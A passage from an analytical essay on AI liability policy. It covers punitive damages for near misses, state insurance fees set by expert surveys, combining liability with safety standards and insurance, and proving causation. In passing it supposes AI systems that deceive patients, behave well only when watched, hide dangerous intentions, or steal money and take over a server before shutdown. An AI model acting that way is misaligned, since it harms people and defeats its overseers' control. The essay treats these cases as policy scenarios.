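In this example, $2bn is the right total only if the near miss was certain to happen. Otherwise, a developer that pays only after near misses will pay too little on average. The developer with a 0.01% yearly chance of causing $1tn of harm causes an expected $100m of harm a year. If near misses with the same causes have a 1% chance of happening each year, the award for each one must be $10bn for the developer to expect to pay $100m a year.

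Weil gives a formula for dividing the bill in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff, and N is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct. CP is that plaintiff's ordinary damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from that conduct. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the catastrophic risk. EP measures how much precautions against that injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of this measure across all compensable injuries. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. A patient deceived by a scheming system would therefore receive a larger punitive award than someone hurt by an ordinary software fault.

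Because CT is an expected amount, the formula allows for near misses that might never have happened. In the example, suppose each near miss causes $10m of compensable harm. If the chance of one is 1% a year, CT is $100,000, and the formula gives the right award of $10bn. But Weil also suggests that estimating CT mostly means finding out how much harm the system has actually done. After one near miss, that figure would be $10m, and the formula would give an award of only $100m. The developer would then expect to pay $1m a year for a risk that costs society $100m.

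The correct award may be more than the developer can pay. With $5bn at stake, the developer in the example would expect to lose only $50m a year to near-miss awards, half of what it should. Without punitive damages, though, it would expect to lose only $500,000 a year, from the 0.01% chance of losing its $5bn in the catastrophe itself. Near-miss awards raise that a hundredfold because near misses are a hundred times as common as the catastrophe. If they were only twice as common, the award would have to be $500bn, and few developers would behave very differently than without it.

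Weil told Filan that his scheme would not work for a system with a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because the award would be too large to pay. He said he had in mind risks between one in a million and one in a hundred. But if we value every life at $10m, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would require at least $80bn in punitive damages, eight times the insurance limit he mentioned. So near-miss damages seem better suited to disasters that kill thousands of people than to extinction.

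### Suppressing near misses

A developer that faces a $10bn award for each near miss will try to have fewer of them. It may make its systems safer, or it may remove only the small failures that lead to lawsuits. Weil told Filan that he worries about the second response.

Suppose the developer can spend $30m a year on research into why its systems deceive people, and this would halve the chances of both a near miss and a catastrophe. Its expected punitive damages would fall from $100m to $50m, so the research is worth funding. The developer has this incentive even if nobody can observe the research. The correct award after a near miss is still $10bn, because both risks fall by the same proportion.

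Now suppose that for $10m the developer can train its systems to behave well in clinical trials and other places where a victim would notice. This halves the chance of a near miss but does not make the catastrophe any less likely. If juries go on awarding $10bn, the training saves the developer $50m a year, as much as the research would, at a third of the cost. After that, the research would save only another $25m, which is less than it costs, so the developer no longer pays for it.

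Weil's formula deals with this in principle. Near misses are now half as common, so the correct award for each one is $20bn. The cheap fix therefore doesn't reduce the $100m a year that the developer expects to pay in punitive damages, and the research is worth buying again. The developer can avoid those damages only by eliminating near misses completely. But to set the award at $20bn, a jury would have to know that the developer had made near misses rarer without making a catastrophe less likely. It would have to observe the developer's care, or at least what that care had achieved.

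Near-miss damages can therefore lead developers to take care that courts can't observe, provided that small and large accidents have the same causes. If the causes differ, courts need much of the information that strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary. Weil sees no strong reason to expect that the cheapest way to prevent small harms would leave the risk of large ones in place, but there is little evidence either way.

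If plaintiffs receive the whole award, they have a strong incentive to bring a near miss to court. Weil has suggested that some of the money might go elsewhere, but then a developer and its victims could both gain by settling quietly for a little more than ordinary damages.

### Whether courts would allow it

American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence. Constitutional due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation, and the patients in Weil's example would receive 200 times their ordinary damages. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that the proposal may be unconstitutional and would require major changes throughout tort law.

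Weil replies that some precedents support high multiples. He also thinks the malice requirement makes little sense if the purpose of punitive damages is to deter conduct that ordinary damages would not deter enough. Polinsky and Shavell argued decades ago for a similar approach, in which the award would make up for the injurers who escape a suit. Courts did not adopt it, and Weil told Filan that they probably won't follow him either. He has more hope for legislation, which could drop the malice requirement and might also answer the constitutional objection, because companies would have fair notice of what they could owe.

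Weil concedes that legislatures rarely make it easier to sue. He thinks AI might be an exception, because if lawmakers were seriously considering a ban on training larger models, making developers pay for their risks would look moderate by comparison. In February 2026 he was still advocating punitive damages for uninsurable risks, along with strict liability and compulsory insurance, according to a talk notice from Harvard College (2026).

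### Whether courts could estimate the risk

A jury would also have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Trout expects these estimates to be improvised and to vary widely from case to case. He thinks this would leave developers so unsure what to fix that they might prefer to spend the money on lawyers.

Weil suggests that experts could test the model and list the ways it might cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would do it. Adding up the expected harm would give a minimum for N, since the experts would probably miss some possibilities. They would have to estimate the risk as it appeared when the developer deployed the model. The near miss is evidence that the model was dangerous, but it also makes this model less likely to cause a catastrophe, because the developer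 will presumably withdraw it. Weil would therefore ask what a reasonable person would have estimated with the information the developer had or should have had. That brings back part of the negligence inquiry, since the plaintiff's lawyers would have to find out what the developer knew.

Weil and Filan discuss a simpler version proposed by the economist Robin Hanson. A court would check the AI system against a list of features that might make it capable of killing everyone, and a fixed formula would increase the award for each feature present. Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and doubts that it would limit discretion much, because many of the features are matters of degree.

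His main reply is that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, even if nobody writes it down. A jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how a system failed.

Weil's argument that juries need only be right on average is weaker when awards are close to the limit of what the developer can pay, because awards that are too high then cannot fully offset awards that are too low. Suppose the correct award is $10bn and the developer has exactly $10bn. If half of juries would award $5bn and half $15bn, the average award is correct. But the developer can pay only $10bn of the larger award, so it expects to pay $7.5bn.

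### Catastrophes without a near miss

If a catastrophe came without warning, there would be no earlier, smaller harm for which a court could award punitive damages. Weil calls this a real limit of his proposal. A system might behave well until it was capable enough to succeed in causing a catastrophe, and a developer that expected this would also expect never to pay damages. Compulsory insurance would not help, because the insurer would also expect never to pay and would charge very little for cover.

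Filan raised this in the interview, suggesting that a very capable system might either do no harm or do great harm and get away with it. Weil replied that systems could fail in less dangerous ways for several reasons. One might want only to finish its clinical trial and not care about being caught afterwards. Another might have larger ambitions but get only as far as stealing some money and taking over a server before its operators shut it down. He also pointed out that near misses don't have to happen to affect developers' behavior. If developers think them likely enough, they will take care to avoid them, and perhaps nobody will ever pay an award.

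It therefore matters how likely developers think near misses are. A developer that believes its systems are safe will expect neither near misses nor catastrophes, while one that believes a dangerous system would hide its intentions will expect catastrophes but no near misses. Weil would want other policies for risks unlikely to give warning.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Trout would charge developers before any accident. A developer that trains a model above a certain size would have to buy cover from the government against uninsurable disasters and pay a fee for each training run. Governments already back private insurers for some losses from terrorism and nuclear accidents. Trout points out that a government cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without help, so it bears these risks whether or not it charges for them.

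The fee would depend on the risk. In the running example, a correct fee would average $100m a year. A developer with $5bn could pay that, but not a $10bn award. The scheme doesn't need a near miss, a plaintiff or a court that survives the disaster. Trout acknowledges that a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe either, but the fee, like a tax on pollution, would still discourage developers from causing one.

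To set the fee, a government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts would estimate in a yearly survey how likely they are. The experts would include the developers' own, since they know the most. Trout would reward good answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and also predicts what the others will say. Suppose 40% of the experts put the chance of a certain disaster above one in 10,000, but on average they had predicted that only 25% would. Those 40% receive more money because their answer was more common than predicted. People tend to take their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so an honest expert can expect his true opinion to be more common than the group predicts. He can therefore expect to earn the most by answering honestly, as long as nearly everyone else does too.

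Developers have a reason to understate the risk, since a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout proposes that the government either make the rewards for the survey large enough to outweigh the savings from lying, or ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee. He would also fine developers for colluding, pay whistleblowers, and make sure that most respondents were independent.

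The fees would help fund safety research that benefits the whole industry, which developers have too little incentive to do under strict liability. Trout proposes quadratic financing, in which the government adds more to a project that several developers support. Under the standard formula, the government would add $12m if four developers gave $1m each, but nothing if one developer gave $4m.

State insurance can also weaken the developer's motive to take care, and Trout warned in his later paper that a badly designed scheme would create severe moral hazard. The danger is smallest for harms far beyond the developer's assets, which the developer would not have paid for anyway, and greatest if the state also covers smaller harms that the developer could have paid for. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would therefore leave these smaller harms to private insurance,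 with the developer clearly liable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends a similar division and suggests that the government could demand security measures or greater transparency in return for its cover.

Weil rejects the American nuclear scheme as a model for AI, because it limits what the industry can owe and leaves the public to bear the rest. He thinks this may be tolerable for nuclear power, since regulators know how to make a plant safe. He wants AI developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves, because nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. Trout's fee partly answers this objection, but only if it rises with the risk each developer creates.

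### Pricing a risk without seeing the care

Trout criticises the fees that the US government charged nuclear plants for its cover. Each fee was the plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number, so an operator could lower it only by building a smaller plant. But he recommends that AI fees depend on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, and one of his sample survey questions asks how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If the fee depended only on computing power, it would have much the same fault. Developers would train fewer or smaller models, but testing them more carefully would not lower the fee.

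Suppose a developer spends $30m a year on hidden care that halves its risk of a $1tn catastrophe. If the experts can see the difference, they lower its fee from $100m to $50m, and the care saves the developer more than it costs. If they can't, the developer pays the same $100m as a careless rival, just as it would under a tax set at the industry average.

The survey is meant to reveal what developers know, but it may work poorly for care that only one company's staff have seen. If they alone know that their testing was careless, their honest answer will not be surprisingly common, so the reward for giving it may be small. If the government ignores a developer's answers about its own models, it discards the opinion of the people who know most about them. Trout himself says researchers need to test the survey method further.

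Weil has a related objection to taxing AI risk in advance. A tax on carbon dioxide works because every tonne does the same damage, whoever emits it. Two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and he doubts that anyone can yet tell which is more dangerous before either causes harm. He told Filan that if the government could assess a model's risk perfectly when a developer deployed it, the government could simply decide whether to allow the deployment.

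So a fee that rewards care still requires somebody to observe that care, but the experts would not have to prove anything, as they would in court. If outside testers had a bad impression of a developer but too little evidence to persuade a judge, they could still give a higher estimate of the risk in Trout's survey, without revealing the developer's secrets. The developer's fee would go up if enough other experts had formed the same impression.

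## Combining liability with standards, capital and insurance requirements

Strict liability does little to motivate a developer that cannot pay damages, and safety standards can only enforce care that an inspector can verify. Legislators can combine the two, as they do for drivers. They can also require a developer to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy insurance before it releases a model.

### A floor, with liability above it

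Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, worked out when liability and regulation together do better than either one alone. In his model, each firm knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator knows only how the harm varies across firms, so it sets one standard for all of them. With a standard alone, the regulator should require the care that suits a firm of average risk, which is too much for the safer firms and too little for the more dangerous ones. Liability lets each firm choose its own level of care, but some victims never sue and some firms can't pay in full.

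A firm that faces both liability and a safety standard will take the care the standard requires or the care that the threat of damages makes worthwhile, whichever is greater. In the running example, suppose one developer has $800m, another has $2bn, and the standard requires moderate care.

| Rule | Developer with $800m | Developer with $2bn | Yearly cost to society, both developers |
|---|---|---|---|
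| Strict liability alone | None | High | $135m |
| Standard alone | Moderate | Moderate | $120m |
| Both | Moderate | High | $115m |

Going from moderate to high care costs another $15m. It would save the first developer only $8m a year in expected damages, so that developer takes moderate care, the minimum. It would save the second developer $20m, so that developer takes high care.

Shavell also found that the standard should usually be lower when firms are liable as well. In his example, firms could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best standard without liability requires each to spend $86.12 on care. If every firm has $80,000 in assets and victims sue after 90% of accidents, the best standard falls to $70. The standard then affects only firms that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because liability leads the others to spend more than $70 anyway. But if firms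 have only $60,000 and victims sue after half of accidents, liability leads no firm to spend more than $86.12, so the best standard returns to that amount and liability adds nothing.

That last case resembles a developer whose worst accident would cost a hundred times what it owns. For such a developer, liability does not justify a lenient standard. Shavell also assumed that the regulator can enforce any level of care it chooses and lacks only information about harm. An AI regulator lacks both that information and the ability to enforce any level of care it chooses. In the running example, the floor is set at moderate care only because inspectors can't verify anything more.

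Sometimes the regulator knows about a danger that firms underestimate. In a variant of Shavell's example, the harm is $10,000 more than firms expect, and the best standard rises from $70 to $81. If the harm is $10,000 less than they expect, the fear of damages already makes them careful enough, so there should be no standard. An AI regulator with access to secret intelligence about bioweapons might know more than developers about the danger, even if it knew less about how their models work.

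Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objected that Shavell's case for joint use depends on courts repeating the same mistake. If victims sue after only half of accidents, courts could double the damages. Schmitz proved that if they did, and all firms had equal assets, using both instruments would never be better than using the right one alone. In the running example, liability would add nothing to the standard if every developer had $800m, and the standard would add nothing to liability if every developer had $2bn. Joint use helps in the table because one developer is richer than the other, and Schmitz showed that unequal wealth can justify it in general. He noted that a regulator could instead apply the standard only to poorer firms, though this might be unacceptable as unequal treatment.

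### A floor under an unpredictable court

Under a negligence rule, there is a different reason to add a standard: firms may not know how much care a court will demand. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) finds that a firm takes too little care if it is very unsure of what the court will demand, and too much if it is only slightly unsure.

A minimum standard raises care in both cases. The firm knows that a court won't accept less care than the regulator does, so it expects a stricter court than it would without the standard. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would demand no particular care, a 25% chance that it would demand moderate care and a 25% chance that it would demand high care. The developer expects to pay $40m a year with no care, $30m with moderate care and $35m with high care, so it takes moderate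 care. If a regulator then requires moderate care, the developer rules out the first possibility and considers the other two equally likely. Its expected cost with moderate care rises to $40m a year, so it switches to high care, which still costs $35m.

So the regulator can set the minimum standard below the level of care it wants. But if firms already overspend on care to satisfy the courts, a minimum standard increases the waste. Kolstad and his co-authors acknowledged that these results depend on how a standard changes firms' expectations. A developer might instead conclude that the regulator has endorsed moderate care and that courts will now accept it.

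Schmitz pointed out that regulation alone could produce the right care in this model, so the model doesn't explain why anyone would add liability. Hidden care could be a reason to add it, but it also weakens the effect of combining the two. In the example, the developer moves to high care because it fears a court would notice anything less. If courts couldn't notice, the developer would take only moderate care, even with the floor in place.

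### Visible and hidden care together

Bhole and Wagner (2008), in *The joint use of regulation and strict liability with multidimensional care*, modeled firms that can take both observable and unobservable care and may escape paying damages. They found that combining regulation with strict liability can be worthwhile even if every firm could pay damages in full.

A change to the running example shows how this can happen. Suppose that named tests, which an inspector can verify, cost $18m and halve the chance of an accident. Hidden research costs $5m and also halves it. Victims win damages after 80% of accidents.

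| Precautions | Yearly chance of an accident | Cost to society | Cost to a strictly liable developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4% | $80m | $64m |
| Hidden research only | 2% | $45m | $37m |
| Named tests only | 2% | $58m | $50m |
| Both | 1% | $43m | $39m |

The developer does only the research under liability alone, and only the tests under a standard alone. When liability and a standard are combined, it does the tests because the standard requires them, and it also does the research because spending $5m on it still saves $16m in damages.

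Courts could get the same result without a standard by raising damages to make up for the cases that victims lose. Bhole and Wagner found that joint use can still do better if society loses something when a firm expects to pay more in damages, and that the option of higher damages strengthens the case for it. In the example, the developer would pay for both precautions voluntarily only if it faced an award of at least $2.25bn. Once a regulator requires the tests, an award of $625m is enough to make the research worthwhile. A standard for visible care can therefore let liability motivate hidden care in developers that could not pay for the whole harm.

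But a standard can also displace hidden care. Without a standard, a developer with only $400m would do the $5m research, because halving a 4% risk saves it $6.4m. If a regulator makes it run the tests first, the research halves only a 2% risk and saves $3.2m, so the developer drops it. The risk is 2% either way, but the developer now spends $18m on tests instead of $5m on research. A regulator that cannot see the research would not know that it had stopped. This can't happen in Shavell's model, where firms choose only how much of a single kind of care to take.

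A more elaborate scheme would let developers choose among sets of rules. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2004), in *On the optimal use of ex ante regulation and ex post liability*, studied a regulator that does not know how much harm a firm could do, although a judge may find out after an accident. They showed that the regulator can achieve the best outcome by offering a menu of standards, rewards and penalties. For instance, a developer might accept a lenient standard along with a very large penalty if its model later did serious damage, an option that would appeal only to a developer that knew its model was fairly harmless. This works only when the regulator can verify care; otherwise, they found no way to avoid the loss from hidden action.

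### Should meeting the standard end liability?

Under a compliance defence, a firm that has met the safety standard owes reduced damages or none. Schwartzstein and Shleifer concluded that compliance should end liability only if the activity is worth having even when a firm wrongly neglects a precaution, and should otherwise only reduce damages. They thought that some vaccines and treatments for the terminally ill might meet this condition but aircraft maintenance would not, and that complete protection should be "quite rare".

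Regulators make mistakes too, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer found that regulation alone does no better than litigation alone when regulators err as often as courts. A regulator that cannot reliably identify dangerous models would be a poor judge of which developers should be immune from liability.

Their model also assumes that a court can always tell whether a firm took precautions and errs only about whether it needed to, so the model does not cover hidden care. A compliance defence does more harm when care is hidden. With complete protection from liability, even the developer with $2bn would take only moderate care. Any discount on damages of more than a quarter would have the same effect, because high care costs an extra $15m and saves $20m in damages. With a 20% discount, the developer would still take high care.

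Protection from liability can still be worth the loss if it leads to enough useful activity. Suppose each model is worth $100m a year to society, but some developers could collect only $50m of that. They would not release a model under strict liability, because high care and expected damages would cost them $55m. With complete protection, they would spend $20m on moderate care and release it, and society would gain $40m per model. Developers that would have released their models anyway would also take less care, at a cost to society of $5m each. Protection is therefore worthwhile if it brings at least one new release for every eight that would have happened anyway.

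The government could get the new releases more cheaply by subsidising them. Slightly more than $5m would lead the reluctant developer to release its model with high care. Schwartzstein and Shleifer rule this out by assuming that governments cannot subsidise firms. Weil thinks governments can and do, and he would encourage beneficial AI with grants, tax credits and prizes rather than by excusing developers from paying for harm. A government that can target its subsidies well has little need for a compliance defence.

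### Requiring assets or insurance

The law could also keep out developers that cannot pay damages. If it required $1.5bn in assets before a developer could release a model, every developer that qualified would have enough at stake to take high care under strict liability. Nobody would have to observe that care, but an official would have to check the developer's accounts and make sure that the money would still be there after an accident and that lenders couldn't claim it ahead of the victims.

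However, the rule excludes useful firms. A developer with $800m might have a model worth $200m a year to society. Under a standard requiring moderate care, the model would cost society only $60m, so excluding the developer would waste $140m.

Compulsory insurance lets smaller firms into the market, but insurers then have to judge how much care those firms take. The table shows what an insurer would charge the developer with $800m for $2bn of cover if premiums equal expected claims.

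| Care the insurer can see | Premium with no care | With moderate care | With high care | Care the developer takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $80m | $40m | $20m | High |
| Only the first $20m | $80m | $40m | $40m | Moderate |
| None | $80m | $80m | $80m | None |

If the insurer can observe care, a developer that could never pay for the accident takes as much care as one that could. If the insurer sees only what a regulator sees, the developer takes the same care as under the standard. If the insurer sees nothing, compulsory insurance can be worse than no insurance, because a developer with $2bn of its own would have taken high care without insurance and takes none with it. Steven Shavell compared compulsory insurance with asset requirements in 2005 and similarly concluded that insurance is more attractive when insurers can observe care and asset requirements when they can't.

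An insurer could restore some of the developer's motive to take care by making it pay the first part of any loss, but a developer with $800m could not bear enough of the loss to make high care worthwhile. Insurance still does some good when the insurer cannot observe care, because the premium discourages releases that are barely worthwhile. An uninsured, careless developer with $800m will release any model that earns more than $32m a year, and an $80m premium raises that threshold to $80m.

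Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models became more capable of doing harm, or to raise enough capital from investors to bear the loss themselves. A developer that could do neither could not deploy the model. He expects insurers to be more cautious than developers, which would help when developers underestimate their own risks. The insurer would have to assess the developer's care, and the government would have to assess the model's capabilities to decide how much cover to require. Weil admits that his proposal is partly regulation.

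### Making lenders and parent companies liable

If a developer cannot pay for all the harm it causes, the law could make whoever finances or owns it liable for the rest. But if a bank can't see how carefully the developer tests, making the bank liable can reduce the developer's care, even though a bank that could lose a billion dollars might be expected to insist on careful testing.

Full lender liability can increase accidents, as the economist Rohan Pitchford showed in 1995, because the lender charges more for its loan and the borrower then has less to lose. For example, a developer with $1.01bn to lose takes moderate care under strict liability, because that care costs $20m and reduces its expected loss by $20.2m. If the law then makes its bank pay the remaining $990m after an accident, the bank must charge about $20m a year more for its loan, even if it trusts the developer to take moderate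 care. The developer now has only about $990m to lose, so moderate care would save it $19.8m, less than the care costs. It stops taking care, and the chance of an accident doubles. If the bank could observe all the developer's care and set its charge accordingly, the same rule would lead the developer to take high care.

A parent company can usually supervise an AI developer better than a bank can, because it can appoint the managers of its subsidiary, read their internal messages and postpone a release. The economist Pommey found that when one party in a firm directs another that might be unable to pay, the party in charge should bear all the penalties. A rich AI company would then gain nothing by putting its riskiest models in a subsidiary that owns little. A court would need to establish who controlled the subsidiary, but control leaves more evidence than how hard researchers looked for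 faults.

### Developers and the companies that build on their models

Many AI products combine one company's general-purpose model with another company's work. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a single provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies using a chatbot that might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. He finds that competition usually leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but that the provider may spend too little because it receives only part of the benefit.

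Suppose the provider could spend $15m on training that would save the agencies $20m in fines and lost business. In Tsoy's model the two sides negotiate the access fee after the provider has spent the money. If they split the gain equally, the fee rises by only $10m, so the provider doesn't do the training.

Making the provider liable may not change this. Tsoy reports that an extension of his model with a liable provider gives similar results, and bargaining could explain why. The training would now save the provider $20m, but the agencies could use that saving to negotiate a fee $10m lower, so the provider would still be $5m worse off. Likewise, a provider that expects to pay damages can pass part of the cost on in its fees. Provider liability would matter more if the agencies were too poor to pay damages, since victims could then claim against the provider's assets. It would matter most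 in catastrophes, which Tsoy's model leaves out because it covers only common, minor failures.

Minimum standards raise safety in his model, although strict ones reduce profits and might drive the provider out of the market. But Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a standard can lower safety if it is weak and applies only to the company that adapts the AI model.

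In a simple case of their model, a developer adds some safety to an AI model and a specialist firm adds more. Each point of safety brings in $4m of revenue, which they split equally, and each company's cost in millions of dollars is the square of the points it adds. Without regulation, each adds one point and earns $3m. If a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 1.8 points, slightly below the existing two, the developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to supply all 1.8. Safety then falls from two points to 1.8, the developer's profit rises to $3.6m, and the specialist's falls to $0.36m, which is still better than leaving the market.

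If the regulator instead requires two points from the developer and four in the finished product, each company adds two points and earns $4m. Both had wanted a safer product, but neither could rely on the other to help pay for it. Laufer and his colleagues conclude that regulators should often set standards for both companies.

Tsoy did not find this backfiring effect. He attributes the difference to the other model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining, but the paper presenting that model describes the effect as robust across many settings. Neither model establishes how real companies would respond. Both assume that a regulator can measure the safety it requires, so a developer could still comply after cutting only the care that the regulator cannot observe.

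### Gap-filler or centrepiece

On the website Lawfare in 2024, Weil disagreed with van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung about whether tort law, under which victims sue for harm, should be central to AI policy or only fill gaps until regulation arrives. According to Weil, his opponents doubted that tort law could deal adequately with very large harms. They also worried that strict liability would hinder innovation, that courts would adapt too slowly, and that some developers would irrationally carry on regardless of what they might owe.

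In response to the point about speed, Weil argues that legislatures should write the liability rules now. Developers respond to the damages they expect, so the rules can influence them before the first verdict. He would use compulsory insurance to restrain reckless developers. He also argues that regulators know too little about frontier models to avoid making some rules too strict and others too lax, so regulation would suppress more useful innovation than liability does for the same reduction in risk.

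He also claims that the few rules that are clearly worth their cost would require things that liable developers would very likely do anyway. In the running example, only developers with more than $1bn at stake would do so. The others need the minimum standard, and if an accident could cost $1tn, even a very rich developer may need it. His position therefore depends on near-miss damages and insurance to make up for what developers can't pay, and both require someone to estimate the risk.

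The gap-filler view has the opposite weakness. If liability shrinks once a regulator sets good standards, developers lose their reason to take care that the standards do not cover. Joint-use theory supports keeping both liability and standards unless liability is too weak to change developers' behavior.

Weil himself sees a role for regulators. A liable developer may still be unable to keep out a foreign government's hackers, so he thinks some security rules and government help may be justified. Courts also cannot compensate for some harms, such as damage to an election, or trace others to their source. In his example, Meta releases an open model, which anyone can copy, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts someone. No court would plausibly hold Meta liable, so he suggests that open models may need direct regulation.

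## What a plaintiff must prove: causation, fault and the developer's records

Tracing harm to its source is difficult in more ordinary cases too. Even under strict liability, victims must prove that the developer's system caused their harm. Under negligence, they must also show what the developer should have done and that doing it would have prevented the injury. Most of the evidence is in the developer's files.

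### But-for cause and proximate cause

An act is a but-for cause of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. Almost every accident has countless but-for causes, so courts also require proximate cause, meaning a close enough connection between the act and the injury. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Foreseeability*, illustrates the difference with an 1899 case in which a tree fell on a speeding streetcar. The speeding was a but-for cause because a slower streetcar would have been somewhere else when the tree fell. But speeding does not make a tree more likely to hit a streetcar, and the court did not treat it as a proximate cause.

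If courts mistakenly find that an injurer did not cause harm that its care could have prevented, the injurer takes too little care. If they mistakenly find that a strictly liable injurer caused harm that no amount of care could have prevented, the injurer still takes the right amount of care but may give up a useful activity.

If an attacker uses an AI model to write malware that shuts down a hospital's network, the hospital may never learn what part AI played, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. It would then have no developer to sue under any liability rule.

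Suppose the police seize the attacker's computer and find out which model he used. The developer can argue that the attacker would have managed without it, either by writing the malware himself or by using a rival's model. If five developers' models could have written the malware, each developer can say that withholding its own model would have made no difference.

The developer can also argue that the attacker's crime came between its conduct and the harm. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer for developers and policymakers, covers both cases where a developer's model causes large-scale harm and cases where other people use the model to cause it. American courts are often reluctant to make one party pay for another's deliberate crime, but less so if the defendant could have foreseen that kind of crime. A developer that tested its model's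 hacking skills before release would find it hard to claim that it could not have foreseen someone using them for a crime.

According to Abungu (2026), foreseeability bears on three questions in a negligence case: whether the developer owed the victim a duty of care, whether it breached that duty, and whether the breach was a proximate cause of the harm. He would have courts decide duty using clear categories that favour plaintiffs, and leave the detailed inquiry into facts for breach and proximate cause. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) proposes judging whether each party behaved responsibly given what it knew of the system's tendencies. On either approach, a court has to find out what the developer knew. If courts must also find this out to decide proximate cause under strict liability, strict liability loses part of the advantage it has when care is hidden.

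AI agents add a difficulty because they may take harmful steps that the user did not choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) distinguishes cases where a person uses an agent purely as a tool, where the two plan together, and where the agent deviates on its own. He would leave the pure tool cases to the ordinary law on defective products and warnings.

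### When victims can trace only some of the harm

Suppose victims can prove causation in only 60% of the accidents that the developer's system causes. An accident does $2bn of harm in the running example, so a strictly liable developer now pays an average of $1.2bn in damages per accident. The table shows what the developer expects to pay each year for care and damages combined.

| Level of care | Victims trace every accident | Victims trace 60% | Victims trace 60%, courts multiply damages by 1/0.6 |
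|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80m | $48m | $80m |
| Moderate | $60m | $44m | $60m |
| High | $55m | $47m | $55m |

With 60% of accidents traced, moderate care is cheapest, so the developer drops the last $15m of care and has twice as many accidents.

Courts could correct this by dividing damages by the share of accidents that victims trace, much as Polinsky and Shavell proposed for injurers who sometimes escape a suit. The developer would pay about $3.33bn for each traced accident and nothing for the others. That averages $2bn per accident, so the developer would again take high care.

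Raising the award to make up for untraced accidents works only if the developer can pay it. When victims trace 60% of accidents, the developer takes high care only if it has more than $2.5bn to lose, compared with $1.5bn if they traced every accident. Victims might trace a far smaller share of malware attacks. If they traced one accident in fifty, the correct award would be $100bn.

The court also has to know what share of accidents victims trace, and nobody can simply count the ones they fail to trace. Even a good estimate for the industry could do harm, because developers influence how easily victims can trace accidents to them. Suppose a developer keeps detailed logs of how people use its model, so victims can trace 90% of its accidents. Without a multiplier, it takes high care and expects to pay $53m a year. If it stops keeping logs and the share falls to 60%, it takes moderate care and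 expects to pay $44m, a saving of $9m a year.

A multiplier based on each developer's own share would remove this temptation, since the developer would expect to pay $55m whether or not it kept logs. But if courts applied the same multiplier of 1/0.6 to every developer, the one with logs would pay $65m even if it took high care, and could save $10m by getting rid of them.

The choice of how to release a model raises the same problem. A developer can let customers use a model on its own servers, where it can record what they do, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) so that anyone can run it privately. Ramakrishnan, lead author of the RAND primer, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that publishing the weights makes misuse both more likely and harder to trace, so the causation requirement gives developers a reason to make the riskier choice.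 Under negligence, the developer must also consider that a court might find the choice itself unreasonable, a deterrent that strict liability lacks. Ramakrishnan uses this as one of several arguments for negligence. The argument is persuasive here because everyone can see how a developer released its model, but it would not help with a developer that quietly kept poor logs.

### Paying for a probability

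Courts normally make a defendant pay for all of the harm if it is more than 50% likely to have caused it, and for none of it otherwise. A company that is always 40% likely to have caused the harm never pays, so this rule gives it no reason to take care. A company that is always 60% likely to have caused the harm pays every time, including for accidents that others caused, and may do too little of a useful activity as a result.

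The alternative is proportional liability, in which a defendant that is 40% likely to have caused the harm pays 40% of the damages. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiffs could not tell which company had made the drug (DES) that injured them. The Supreme Court of California let them recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. Ben-Shahar explains Shavell's proof that proportional liability leads to the right amount of care and activity. A manufacturer that causes 40% of the harm pays 40% of the damages in every case, so its total payments equal the harm it caused.

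That proof requires the court's percentages to reflect each defendant's care, which market shares do not. Suppose five developers each have a fifth of the market and face the risks in the running example, and nobody can tell whose model caused an accident. If damages are split by market share, each developer pays $400m after every accident. Moving from no care to moderate care lowers a developer's own chance of causing an accident by two percentage points, which saves it $8m a year in damages but costs $20m. So none of them takes care, and each pays $80m a year, although each would pay only $55m if they all took high care. A developer would need more than half the market to find moderate care worthwhile, and more than three-quarters for high care. Ben-Shahar reports Marino's similar finding that companies free-ride on one another's care under market-share liability.

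Market-share liability would still raise the cost of releasing models, so developers would release fewer. To encourage care as well, a court would have to give the careful developer a smaller share, which it could calculate only if it could observe care. If one developer took high care and the other four took none, the careful one would cause one accident in every 17 and should pay a seventeenth of each award.

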